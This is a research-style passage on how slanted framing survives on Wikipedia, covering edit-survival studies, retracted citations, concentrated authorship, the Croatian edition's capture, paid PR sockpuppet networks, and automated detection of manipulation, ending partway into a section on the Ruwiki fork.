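Zhang tracked ordinary sentences on a contested subject, which are closer to persistent framing. The study covers 76,525 sentences in 537 English articles related to climate change, from "Greta Thunberg" to "Cattle", up to December 2021. 48,643 editors revised them. Zhang matched sentences by similar meaning, so a reworded sentence could count as a new version of the old one instead of a deletion and an addition.

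For each article, Zhang separately modeled the time until someone next revised the sentence, then pooled the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio above 1 means the next revision tends to come sooner than in the comparison group.

| The latest edit to the sentence | Compared with | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered editor made it | An ordinary registered editor | 1.65 (1.59 to 1.71) | The rate of revision is 65 percent higher |
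| An editor whom administrators later blocked made it | An ordinary registered editor | 1.32 (1.25 to 1.39) | The rate is 32 percent higher |
| An administrator or other privileged editor made it | An ordinary registered editor | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.96) | The rate is about 6 percent lower |
| Its editor had changed the sentence, someone else had changed it, and the editor changed it again | Someone who had not edited the sentence before | 1.39 (1.29 to 1.50) | The rate is 39 percent higher during back-and-forth editing |
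| The sentence has had one more earlier revision | The same sentence with one fewer | 0.98 (0.975 to 0.982) | The rate is about 2 percent lower for each earlier revision |

If these rates stayed constant, a sentence that would normally go 100 days without a change would go about 61 days after an unregistered editor's edit and about 107 days after a privileged editor's. The benefit of being an administrator is thus very small. It is also inconsistent, since it was statistically significant in 59 articles and significantly reversed in 26. The disadvantage of unregistered editing was significant in 213 articles and reversed in only seven. Zhang could see only the rights that editors held when the data were collected, so some of the "privileged" edits came from people who got their rights after making them.

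The effect of earlier revisions accumulates, so after ten of them a sentence's rate of revision is about 19 percent lower (0.979 to the tenth power is 0.81). But the sentences in the study were modified fewer than three times on average, so the effect was small for most of them.

Zhang also found that text is slightly more stable after somebody has changed it to contest the earlier version (a hazard ratio of 0.92). Arguments about a sentence tend to end, even on climate change, and whoever prevails can expect the wording to last somewhat longer than usual. Back-and-forth editing is associated with less stable text, possibly because restoring a sentence draws attention to it, or because people fight over sentences that would have been unstable anyway.

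A revision in this study can be anything from a corrected typo to a complete reversal of meaning. The hazard ratios therefore describe how soon somebody revises a sentence, not how soon its slant disappears. Elena's edit to Pellworth's article would count as a revision even though the criticism would still be there.

### The editor and the article

Whether an edit lasts depends on who made it as well as on its content. In samples of article edits up to 2013, Tran and colleagues found that editors reverted 35 percent of the first edits from new accounts and 30 percent of unregistered edits, but only 5.5 percent of edits from accounts that had edited before. The gap was about as large after 2013.

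Halfaker and colleagues studied about 1.4 million revisions by registered editors and found little sign that people learn what other editors will accept. Among editors who stayed for at least a year, the risk of being reverted hardly changed over time. Editors who were often reverted tended to leave, which makes those who remain look more skilled. Someone whose early contributions are unobjectionable would, from the start, resemble the editors who stay.

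The same study provides evidence that age itself protects text, beyond indicating its quality. Editors were more likely to revert the removal of words that had survived more revisions. Each standard deviation increase in how established the removed words were raised the odds of a revert by about 18 percent, after allowing for the experience and record of the editor who removed them. Removing words written by people who had been active on the article in the previous two weeks also raised the odds, by about 26 percent per standard deviation. That effect was just as strong when the editor removing the words was experienced and had a good record. A framing that has been in place for years is therefore somewhat harder to change, although long-lived words may also simply be better.

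Yardım and colleagues built a model that predicts survival without reading the text at all. It knows only who edited which article. The probability that editor u's change to article i is accepted is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d + b)))

where s is the editor's skill, d is the article's difficulty and b is a constant. The program learns all three from past edits. Suppose b is 2 and an editor has a skill of 1. On an article with difficulty 0, the edit has a 95 percent chance of surviving. On one with difficulty 3, the same editor's chance falls to 50 percent. A fuller version of the model also allows for editors who do well on some topics and badly on others.

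The model was trained on the French and Turkish Wikipedias and tested on how well it found bad edits, meaning those with a quality score below 0.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect, guessing at the average rate scored 0.13 for the French edition. Using only the editor's identity raised the score to 0.31, and adding the article's identity raised it to 0.40. A specialised program that used more than 80 pieces of information about each edit scored 0.45. Knowing which article was edited therefore helps a great deal in predicting whether an edit will last.

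Ten French articles that earlier researchers had identified as the most controversial, including those on Jesus, Islamophobia and the nuclear power debate, had a median difficulty higher than that of 99.7 percent of all articles. In the English edition, Flöck and colleagues found that new text in the 1,000 most-revised articles became less likely to last 48 hours than new text in general. An advocate who adds a paragraph about caged hens to the page of a mid-sized food company will probably meet much less resistance than one who adds it to a page on animal rights.

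### Sourced mistakes that nobody fixes

A sourced statement can stay in a Wikipedia article for years after its source has been publicly discredited. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,181 citations in the English Wikipedia of retracted papers, which are scientific articles that journals have withdrawn because of error, misconduct or other problems. Of these citations, 845 (71.6 percent) were problematic because editors had added them before the retraction, or had added them afterward to an article that did not mention it.

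The researchers measured how long it took, once a paper was both retracted and cited, for someone to remove the citation or put a warning in the article's text. The median was 1,344 days, about 3.7 years. When the study ended in October 2024, 278 of the citations were still uncorrected.

This is a strict definition of a correction. A Wikipedia program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers in the reference list, but Shi and colleagues did not count its notes as corrections because many readers never look there. The strict definition is also more useful for language models, because developers often discard the footnotes, including the bot's warnings. A citation that lasted the median time would have appeared in about 44 monthly snapshots of the article.

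Attention clearly affected how quickly citations were corrected. Citations of open-access papers took about half as long to correct as citations of paywalled papers. Citations that the article had described as disputed from the start also took about half as long. Corrections were faster on pages with more editors but slower for papers that other scientists had cited often, perhaps because editors hesitated to remove a well-known result.

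Retractions are among the easiest sourcing problems to identify because journals publish notices and databases collect them, but there is no such notice for slant. Wikipedians can also act faster once they have agreed on a source's reliability. Johnson and colleagues report that the median time a source stays in articles falls to about a third once the community has judged it unreliable. But a slanted paragraph can rely entirely on sources that everybody accepts, so editors can't identify it by checking a list of unreliable sources.

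### Studies that come closer to slant

Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, studied the survival of true but one-sided facts in four randomised trials. They added true statements to the Wikipedia pages of US senators, choosing at random whether each statement was positive or negative and whether it had a citation. They found substantial evidence that editors favour positive information.

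The researchers assigned the statements at random, so differences between editors who normally write praise and those who normally write criticism cannot explain the result. The result suggests that a flattering slant may be easier to maintain than a critical one, even when both consist of facts. However, senators have supporters and staff with a reason to watch their pages. An unflattering fact about a food company or a fishing method might meet less opposition, or more if the company pays someone to look after its article. The trials also tested single facts, whereas a framing can depend on the order and proportion of many facts.

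Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, measured the slant of whole articles on US politics by searching for phrases that one party uses more than the other. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* gives "death panels", "civil rights" and "estate taxes" as examples. About 28,000 articles contained enough of this language to score. Greenstein and Zhu also examined earlier versions, at most ten per article. This gave them 647,000 entries, of which 237,000 included at least some of the phrases, according to Conversable Economist's *is wikipedia politically biased* (2012).

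Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia's political articles leaned towards the Democrats in the early years, and that the lean diminished over the following decade. This happened mainly because people wrote new articles with the opposite slant, not because editors revised existing ones. Most articles had a slant when they first appeared and changed only mildly afterwards. Articles with more contributors became more neutral, but Greenstein and Zhu add that most articles receive little attention.

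This is the best available evidence that slant lasts, but it has limits. An article can use a party's phrase to explain or criticise it, counting phrases cannot detect a missing fact, and the data are more than 14 years old. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that editors gradually remove the slant from each article. If it still holds, an article's original author influences its framing more than most later editors do, and a model trained on that article will learn from a text that never became balanced.

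Readers who notice a slant can add a neutrality tag, a banner for articles whose balance is in dispute. *Mind Your POV* (2018) examined articles that had such a tag in early 2013, using ten word lists that represent different kinds of biased language. Nine of the ten showed a statistically significant change in trend while a tag was active, so editors do seem to respond when somebody points out a problem. Yet some of the articles had carried their tag for more than three years, and most slanted articles presumably never get one.

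Nobody seems to have tracked individual slanted edits from their appearance until the slant was gone, although the methods exist. In *A productive clash of perspectives?*, Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and colleagues (2017) trained a program to classify edits to German articles on alternative medicine as favouring conventional medicine, favouring alternative medicine or neutral, and used the results to predict how the articles would develop. A study of slant survival could combine a similar classifier with Zhang's method of following sentences through rewordings, and compare slanted additions with neutral ones that similar editors made to the same articles. Human readers would still need to judge what the articles had left out.

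## How few people can hold an article's framing

A slanted paragraph can last because its author defends it or because nobody else objects, and either way very few people may be involved. A few thousand accounts wrote almost half of the text that readers saw in Wikipedia's early years, and one person can write most of a neglected article.

### Concentration across the encyclopedia

*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) weighted each editor's contribution by how often people read it. An editor earns one "persistent word view" each time a reader opens an article containing a word the editor wrote. Very common words don't count.

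In the article on Pellworth Foods, the fictional maker of ready meals, Asha wrote, "Pellworth broke its promise to stop buying eggs from cages." Without "its", "to" and "from", the sentence has seven words. If readers open the article 100 times a day and nobody changes the sentence for 30 days, Asha earns 7 × 100 × 30 = 21,000 word views. When Elena replaces "broke" and "promise", she starts earning credit for her two words, while Asha still earns it for the other five.

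The researchers had detailed server logs for only one month in 2007, so they estimated earlier traffic:

views per day then = views per day in 2007 × (all Wikipedia views then ÷ all views in 2007) × (articles in 2007 ÷ articles then)

By this formula, an article with 1,000 daily views in April 2007 had about 298 in June 2004. The method assumes that the relative popularity of articles hardly changed.

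Priedhorsky and colleagues analysed 58 million edits by 4.2 million editors, up to October 2006. The 10 percent of editors with the most edits accounted for 86 percent of word views. The top 0.1 percent, about 4,200 editors, accounted for 44 percent, and their share was growing.

Earlier research that the paper cites counted edits instead, and found that editors with at least 10,000 edits made more than half of all edits in 2002 but only 20 percent by mid-2006. Both results can be true, because a regular editor's words may last longer than a newcomer's or appear in more popular articles.

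Word views also don't count some of the work that keeps a framing in place. An editor gets no credit for deleting criticism or for restoring deleted text, which is credited to whoever originally wrote it. An editor who only did this work could continue for years and still score zero.

The English edition is much bigger now, but it still has few editors for its size. It has about one active editor for every 28 articles, even counting people who fix a single typo.

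Even a prominent article can depend on a small group of regular editors. "Russian invasion of Ukraine" was the second most viewed English Wikipedia article of 2022, with 50.6 million views. Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024), in *Wikipedia in Wartime*, looked for experienced editors to interview about the war, starting with the 40 people who had posted most on that article's talk page. Only 22 of them had kept editing on the subject month after month, discussed it constructively and seemed open to contact. Interviewees who were asked to suggest other editors frequently named each other.

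### Control of a single article

The 4,200 accounts at the top of the 2006 ranking did not share a common aim. The highest-scoring editor had worked on 18,000 articles but accounted for only 0.5 percent of all word views, and the top ten together accounted for 2.6 percent. Changing how Wikipedia as a whole frames its subjects would therefore take a great many people who agreed with each other, though one or two may be enough to change the framing of a single article that few people edit.

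A large readership protects an article less than one might expect. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. In January 2006 somebody deleted the entire text of the article "Message", which people edited on average only once every 19 days. It stayed empty for 35 hours, during which readers opened it an estimated 120,000 times. Readers who leave an empty page unrepaired are unlikely to correct a paragraph that gives too much space to one criticism.

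Even a few attentive editors can make a slant much less likely to last. Suppose each person who follows an article has a 10 percent chance per month of noticing a slant and removing it. The slant then has a 28 percent chance of lasting a year if one such person follows the article, and a 2 percent chance if three do and they act independently. The 10 percent is invented, but for any similar figure the first few watchers account for most of the drop in the slant's chance of lasting.

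If the editors who introduced a slant defend it, one person watching the article may not be enough to remove it. The three-revert rule allows each editor three reverts a day on a page, so two who agree can make six while a lone opponent can make three. Coordinated editors are supposed to share a single allowance, but the opponent would first have to convince an administrator that they are connected.

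Wikipedia's rules also make it somewhat easier to keep a fact out of an article than to keep it in, because whoever wants to include disputed text has to win other editors' agreement, and on a quiet talk page there may be nobody else to ask.

### Taking over a language edition

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules and chooses its own administrators. On the Croatian edition, a small group of administrators used this independence to control the content from at least 2011 until 2020. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) interviewed 15 people to find out how the group did this and why the same thing didn't happen on the closely related Serbian edition.

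The Croatian edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time their leader was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. One interviewee, who had worked on misconduct cases across Wikipedia, said that another leading member installed friends as administrators and gave two people access to the technical data behind accounts. One of those two later fabricated data to clear him in an abuse investigation. The group made decisions in private chat channels and presented them as the community's view. It also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections.

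Editors who objected had little recourse. The edition had no written policy on blocking accounts, and its page on administrators did not explain how to remove an administrator. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech when blocking an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias. A former editor recalled that administrators watched the list of recent changes and repeatedly deleted contributions on LGBT subjects for supposed faults in language or style.

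Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp". Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran Jasenovac during the Second World War, and other major editions correctly called it a concentration and extermination camp. The article also gave historians' victim numbers the same weight as the much lower estimates of known denialists. Other content was plainly false. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists examples from the Wikimedia Foundation's assessment, including a claim that Hitler attacked Poland after Poles committed genocide against Germans. The assessment concluded that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

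Editors had complained since about 2007, and a Facebook page began exposing the articles in 2013. Several attempts to regain control failed. The Record credits the Foundation with banning the leading administrator in November 2020, but Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the ban came from a request for comment, in which volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects discussed the evidence. The Foundation published its assessment in June 2021. Its author, an anonymous outside expert, warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and suggested merging the edition back into the Serbo-Croatian one.

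Kharazian and colleagues' figures for the four related editions only partly support the explanation that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was small.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month since 2016 | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | about 1,200 |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | about 2,100 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | about 2,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | about 11,400 |

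The Croatian edition had fewer editors than the Serbian edition but more editors per article. It had few editors partly because the hostile administrators had driven people away during the takeover.

Kharazian and colleagues propose three causes instead. The edition was a valuable target because it had many readers and its subject matter appealed to nationalists. Its leaders appointed people they knew, whereas the Serbian founders had at first offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. It also relied on personal authority, while the Serbian edition had written rules. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews after the event and mainly on a comparison of two editions that also differed in other ways. The researchers point to a similar pattern on the Azerbaijani edition, where editors complained of unfair blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made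 in private groups. The complaint process ended in 2019 with the removal of one administrator.

### Hiding the client

The people who edited Wikipedia for Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, controlled no administrators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* summarises the Bureau's January 2026 investigation, which drew on six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work. Portland used a middleman because it had been caught editing Wikipedia before. "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught," one former employee said.

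One client, Qatar, was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup and wanted readers to stop seeing the worst criticism first. The editors qualified negative reports or buried them under more favourable material, and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. In a later newsletter, *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the Bureau also lists one of Libya's rival governments and a failing billion-dollar philanthropy project as clients.

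That project was AGRA, which promotes industrial farming in Africa with support from the Gates Foundation. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that is itself critical of AGRA, reports in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that the editors removed independent evaluations of the project's performance. The article quotes the Bureau's finding that one person ran a network of 26 sockpuppets. Wikipedia eventually banned the network on suspicion of paid editing, and other editors reverted the changes to AGRA's page after the exposure.

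The Bureau has evidence of edits made on Portland's behalf between 2016 and 2024, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Web3 Consulting made many of the edits up to 2021. Portland did not respond to the Bureau, but it has denied having a relationship with Web3 Consulting. The whole operation spanned eight years, but individual changes may have lasted for much less time.

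The changes were deliberately small. Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told the Bureau that professionals know small, incremental edits are likely to last longer. This fits what is known about which edits survive, since editors look for damage and false statements, and a new qualifying clause is neither. Using 26 accounts probably helped too, because a single account that softened pages about Qatar, Libya and African farming would have looked odd to anyone who checked its contributions.

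### One account and the Al Jazeera articles

The Cipher Brief's *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives* (2026) makes a similar accusation against a single account that has edited openly, under three successive names, since 2023. By The Cipher Brief's count, the account wrote more than 40 percent of the current text about the Al Jazeera Media Network, the Qatari broadcaster, and more than 27 percent of the text about Al Jazeera English. It also wrote 68.2 percent of "Al Jazeera effect", an article on the network's influence, and made 71 of the 83 edits to that article in the first months of 2026.

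The introduction to the article on Al Jazeera's Arabic channel had mentioned that four Arab states demanded in 2017 that Qatar close the network. In one of its first changes, the account moved this to a section on controversies and put praise for the network's journalism in its place. It later removed the names of senior Qatari figures from another introduction, along with a "state media" label. In January 2026 it deleted about 6,500 words in a single day on the network's funding, governance and editorial policy, subjects on which another editor had spent years adding sourced material. The Cipher Brief attributes the first account's success to its faster pace and better command of procedure.

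The article's two writers have their own position. Toby Dershowitz works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which describes itself as a non-partisan research institute. In *Who won a 14th century battle*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bri and Kolbe (2026) call the foundation a pro-Israel lobbying group and note that Israel has banned Al Jazeera. The other writer, Ashley Rindsberg, founded NPOV, an outlet that reports on Wikipedia.

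Bri and Kolbe also found that the writers misleadingly describe Qatar as among the countries that Reporters Without Borders ranks least free for journalism. The organisation placed it 75th, in the better half of its list and 41 places above Israel. Another problem is visible in the article itself, where the writers complain that editors have softened the phrase "primarily funded by Qatar" but quote the current Wikipedia text as "primarily funded by the government of Qatar".

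These errors do not invalidate the counts and dates, which anyone can check in the page histories. Bri and Kolbe also accept that the edits may be worth studying. The claim about motive is harder to support. The writers concede that no public evidence links the account to Qatar or Al Jazeera, but they call the inference of a link strong, citing the account's registration shortly before the 2022 World Cup and the $37 that its owner paid to read an academic paper. An enthusiast could have done both. Writing 68 percent of an article is not evidence of slant either, because on an obscure subject it may mean only that nobody else was interested.

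Whatever the motive, one account appears to have kept the emphasis of several articles in place for more than two years despite a determined opponent. The Cipher Brief reports no sanction against the account.

### Editors who disagree

That opponent was largely alone, and slant is harder to maintain when several people with different views edit the same page. Greenstein and Zhu found that political articles became more neutral as more people contributed to them. Kharazian and colleagues cite research by Feng Shi and others on "the wisdom of polarized crowds", which found that politically mixed teams wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than like-minded teams. The suggested reason is that mixed teams argue for longer on the talk page and so have to consider more points of view.

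An editor of the Serbian Wikipedia described its contributors as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought this mixture had stopped conflicts from escalating. These accounts can't establish that disagreement improves an article, since politically mixed groups of editors may form mostly on prominent pages, which get more scrutiny anyway.

The 13 experienced editors whom Kurek and colleagues interviewed between October 2023 and January 2024 agreed that both Russia-aligned and Ukraine-aligned accounts had heavily disrupted English Wikipedia's articles on the war in Ukraine. New accounts mostly filled talk pages with complaints and personal attacks. Experienced accounts did more damage because some of the people behind them knew Wikipedia's policies well enough to misapply them in their side's favour, a practice Wikipedians call "wiki-lawyering".

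The interviewees saw no conclusive evidence that a government was behind any of it. This doesn't rule out government involvement, since a competent operation would try to look like ordinary volunteers. The researchers also chose interviewees who had helped maintain these articles and may therefore judge them kindly.

Still, the defences were substantial. Before the invasion, editors had agreed to reject most Russian state media as sources. Administrators then placed the entire topic under extended confirmed protection, which applied to only four other topics on the English edition. The interviewees thought this reduced disruption but did not end it. The work was tedious. One interviewee was willing to spend time on it but "not willing to get kicked in the teeth for it", and several felt burnt out.

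*Study* (Hindi, 2024), the University of Michigan's summary of the research, reports that peripheral articles about the war were more vulnerable, and that editors often took longer to find and remove biased or false text there. A contributor who meets resistance on the main article can move to one about a minor battle or a little-known politician.

### Whether the regulars are the small group

Some critics think the main threat comes from established editors rather than outsiders. These editors know the rules, page protection does not block their accounts, and they decide which sources are reliable. Larry Sanger makes a version of this charge when he complains that a single outlook is presented as neutral. Kharazian and colleagues review research that gives the charge some general support, including a finding that most large projects of this kind become oligarchic as they grow, because a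 small group of early leaders consolidates its power.

The most specific accusations concern Israel and the Palestinians. The Algemeiner's *Wikipedia, Qatar, and the Future of Knowledge* (2026), an opinion article, argues that "activist editors retain outsized control over key articles". *Wikipedia Bans Leader of Pro-Hamas Edit Gang* (2026), from the American outlet Pirate Wires, reports that Wikipedia permanently banned one of its most influential editors. The article accuses the editor of coordinating more than a million changes. It relies partly on reporting by Rindsberg's NPOV, so it is not fully independent of the Al Jazeera allegations.

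Critics also say the penalties are uneven or come too late. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* quotes a complaint that the Arbitration Committee had banned pro-Israel editors for recruiting support outside the site but was lenient with editors on the other side. An administrator who had not seen the evidence told the newspaper that the committee usually bans the leaders from the site and the others from the topic. *Damage Done*, by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, adds that even banned editors' work remains unreviewed. If so, a framing stays in place after the editors who defended it are banned.

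The site's defenders reply that biased editors can still produce a neutral article together. In support, Johnson and colleagues point to the decline in political slant during Wikipedia's first decade and to similar trends in articles that Wikipedians consider controversial. The wartime editors argued instead that volunteers both write and apply the policies, whereas companies such as Facebook impose theirs from above. The ban on an influential editor can support either side. If the accusation was accurate, an insider abused the system, but a committee that editors elect removed that person.

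When Elon Musk used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's Portland investigation to attack Wikipedia, the Bureau defended the site and said it is hard to publish misinformation there. That may be right, but critics object largely to Wikipedia's emphasis and choice of sources, which this defense does not address.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the regular editors on a given topic differ enough to correct each other. Concentration alone doesn't settle this, because a hundred people who write most of the articles on a subject could keep them balanced if they disagreed, or slant them without any plan if they shared an outlook. The answer probably varies by topic, so an average for the whole site could hide slanted coverage of some subjects. The critics have made a good case that editors coordinated in some disputes, but not that the regulars as a whole act as one group.

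### When a few people are enough

On the English Wikipedia, low attention from other editors reduces the number of people needed to hold an article's framing more than any other factor. One patient person can hold the framing of a page that nobody else follows, and can do the same for dozens of such pages by spending more time, without recruiting helpers. On the main article about a war, the same person would face about twenty experienced regulars. The volunteers who add material on animal welfare to articles about food companies work mostly on pages that nobody else follows.

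In a small language edition, a few people can influence the rules as well as the articles. Johnson and colleagues count 126 editions with a written neutrality policy, out of more than 300, so in many editions an objector has no local policy to cite. But the Serbian edition was also fairly small, and its open appointments and written rules seem to have protected it.

A small group that controls the administrators can make up for its lack of numbers by blocking whoever disagrees. This is much less likely on the English edition, which has hundreds of administrators and established ways of removing them. An interviewee with experience of several editions told Kharazian and colleagues that private cliques pose little risk on such mature projects.

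Editors who follow the sourcing rules have less need for that power. The Croatian group published false claims from fringe sources, which ordinary editors would have had good grounds to delete, so it needed blocks and rigged elections to keep them. Portland's editors mostly adjusted emphasis and needed no special rights, but they hid who was paying them, which gave Wikipedia a reason to ban them once somebody noticed. An unpaid person who used one account and cited sources accurately would not give other editors these grounds for deletion or a ban.

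## How well manipulation is detected

Editors and researchers look for manipulation in the text of edits, the behaviour of accounts, and the connections between accounts, pages and sources. Their programs are good at finding obvious damage and articles about invented subjects. The programs have much less evidence to work with when somebody openly adds true, sourced statements to an article about a real company, and researchers have rarely tested them on such edits.

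### Scoring each edit

Wikimedia runs machine-learning models that estimate how likely editors are to revert each new edit, so that patrollers can check the riskiest ones first. More than 250 Wikipedia projects need patrolling, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *CRS*, a plan for adding these scores to the list of recent changes. The plan uses a "language-agnostic" model, so each language doesn't need its own. *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, a draft description of the model, says it predicts reverts whether or not the editor acted in good faith.

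A second model also analyses the words themselves. Its developers trained it on edits in 47 languages and found that it was more accurate than ORES, Wikipedia's older scoring system, and less biased against certain groups of contributors. Both models were scoring Wikipedia edits in 2026, as discussions on Wikimedia Phabricator show.

A third model covers Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, which receives about ten edits per second. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes how patrollers can rank edits by the model's scores, or software can automatically revert any edit that scores above a strict threshold.

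Wikimedia's engineers installed the Wikidata model in late 2025 and published some of its scores in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*. When they switched from a saved list of the names of Wikidata's entries to looking up the current names, one edit's estimated risk rose from 5 to 44 percent and another's fell from 73 to 54 percent, although the edits had not changed. The sample was only six edits, and the engineers were testing the installation rather than the model's accuracy. Still, changes this large are a good reason to use the scores to choose which edits to review rather than to judge them.

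The bigger limitation for detecting slant is that the models predict only whether editors will revert an edit. Suppose editors have reverted five of every 100 accurately sourced paragraphs about food companies' broken promises on eggs. A perfect revert model would give the next such paragraph a 5 percent risk, which would put it far down the patrollers' list. The prediction would be correct, but patrollers couldn't use it to judge whether the paragraph belongs in the article. If someone builds up the slant through ten small edits over a year, the model scores each edit separately and gives each a low score.

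### Invented articles

Kumar and colleagues, who measured how long hoax articles survive, also built a program to recognise them. They trained and tested it on 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day, and on 301 genuine articles created on the same days. The program classified about 91 percent of the articles correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

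The creator's editing history and the links between the pages an article links to were more useful for detecting hoaxes than the article's wording. About a quarter of the successful hoaxes came from accounts registered less than an hour earlier, compared with 3 percent of the genuine articles. An article about a real battle links to articles on generals, towns and a war that also link to one another, and a hoaxer finds this hard to imitate.

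The researchers then compared the program with people. They paired 64 hoaxes with 64 genuine articles of similar length and formatting to make 320 pairs, and asked ten paid raters per pair to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The raters were right 66 percent of the time and the program 86 percent. When the researchers limited the program to features a reader can see, such as length and the number of links, it scored 47 percent, which is no better than chance.

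This comparison is somewhat unfair to both the raters and the restricted program. The raters could not check references or look up an account's history, as Wikipedia's patrollers can. The researchers had deliberately matched the articles on their visible features, which left the program almost nothing to use. The raters also tended to suspect short, plainly formatted articles, although the hoaxes in the pairs were usually longer than the genuine articles.

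Slanted articles would mostly lack the clues that gave the program its advantage. In a real case like the fictional Pellworth Foods example, the company would exist and have newspaper coverage, and its article would link to ordinary pages about food and farming. The person who added the fine to the introduction could have been editing for years.

### Accounts run by the same person

Anyone who suspects sockpuppetry can ask for an investigation but must provide evidence. An administrator or a specialised clerk first compares the accounts' behaviour. If it looks suspicious, the case goes to a CheckUser, one of the people with access to IP addresses. Miller, Smith and colleagues, in *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, counted 52 CheckUsers in 2022.

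Researchers have tried to automate the comparison of behaviour. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) draws on 23,160 investigations. Meta-learning trains a model on many small problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples. The study treats each investigation as a separate problem, because the habits that give away one person may not give away the next. It used 12,194 cases for training and 1,355 for testing.

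An investigation in this collection contains about 970 contributions on average, a third of them from the main account or its sockpuppets. Their messages average only 45 characters, so a program needs many messages from an account before it can recognise a person's style.

This kind of detection could help against a network like the 26 accounts in the Portland case, but it only tests whether two accounts belong to the same person. It would miss three friends who each write in their own way, or a lone editor who uses one account. A match also doesn't show that the edits are biased, since a sockpuppet's edits can be perfectly balanced.

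### Shared pages and shared sources

Mapping the connections between accounts can reveal patterns that a single edit does not show. Miller and colleagues tried this for the company CASM Technology and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. A contest sponsored by the US State Department recognised the work before they published it.

Researchers started with the English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, which 1,766 users had edited by March 2022. Administrators had blocked 89 of them. Three were malfunctioning bots, which left 86 accounts to study. Administrators had blocked 41 of these for suspected sockpuppetry or because of a CheckUser's findings, and others for vandalism, abuse or unsourced claims.

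The 86 accounts had made 794,771 edits to 332,990 pages. The researchers built a network linking each account to the pages it had edited, and kept the 22,335 pages that at least two of the accounts had edited. Three accounts overlapped heavily on airports and commercial aviation. Another cluster, on Iraq, Libya and Islamic State, included known sockpuppets.

Miller and colleagues thought the map might show people dividing their edits among several accounts to avoid scrutiny. Their best support comes from an administrator's comments in a sockpuppet investigation. The administrator had noticed that two accounts both wrote about airports, air crashes and politics but hardly ever edited the same articles. One had recently edited the iPhone 12 page, and the other had made similar changes to the iPhone 13 and 13 Pro pages. This is suggestive, but the administrator found the pattern by comparing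 edits, not by using the map.

The researchers also traced the sources that the 86 accounts had added. Of the accounts' 681 edits to the war article, 22 linked to sites that the analysts considered state-sponsored or state-affiliated. They judged 16 of these edits contentious and in line with narratives the Kremlin promotes. Some were close to framing, such as those that made Russia's arguments more prominent by adding Kremlin quotations and press releases.

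Miller and colleagues mapped which editors had added the same links and found an unregistered editor who had not been blocked and whose changes copied a known sockpuppet's almost word for word. This is the study's most convincing example of detection, because the repeated wording is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared interest in airports.

Links to suspect sites are a weaker signal on their own. The list of such sites included two American conservative outlets, TheBlaze and WND, and Ukraine's state news agency. The researchers found 2,421 edits by the accounts that added a link to a listed site. The page with the most such edits was a list of traffic collisions, and the article on the 2021 Formula One championship had more than the one on Crimea's political status. Russian news agencies also report on car crashes, and an editor may cite them just because they are available.

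Miller and colleagues do not attribute the edits to a state, because political conviction, payment and government orders can all produce the same behaviour, and large-scale methods cannot supply enough context to tell them apart. They also emphasise that overlapping interests do not imply coordination. They did not compare the blocked accounts with unblocked ones, so it is unclear how unusual the patterns were.

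They do describe one case as a clear sign of a strategic effort by a state. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven editors linked to a group in mainland China and removed administrator powers from 12 other people. The Foundation was worried about infiltration of elected positions and of roles with access to personal data. A map of article edits would not reveal that kind of infiltration.

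Network analysis is the most likely of these methods to find a group that slants many articles with true statements. Volunteers who add material on animal welfare to articles about a hundred food companies would probably show up as a cluster, especially if they cited the same investigations. But a hundred aviation enthusiasts would probably show up as one too, so somebody would still have to read the edits and decide whether they give the subject too much space.

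### Comparison with an original

Manipulation is much easier to detect when a copy of the unmanipulated text is available. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) studied Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia that launched in June 2023 with articles copied from the Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors then changed some of these articles to comply with Russian law.

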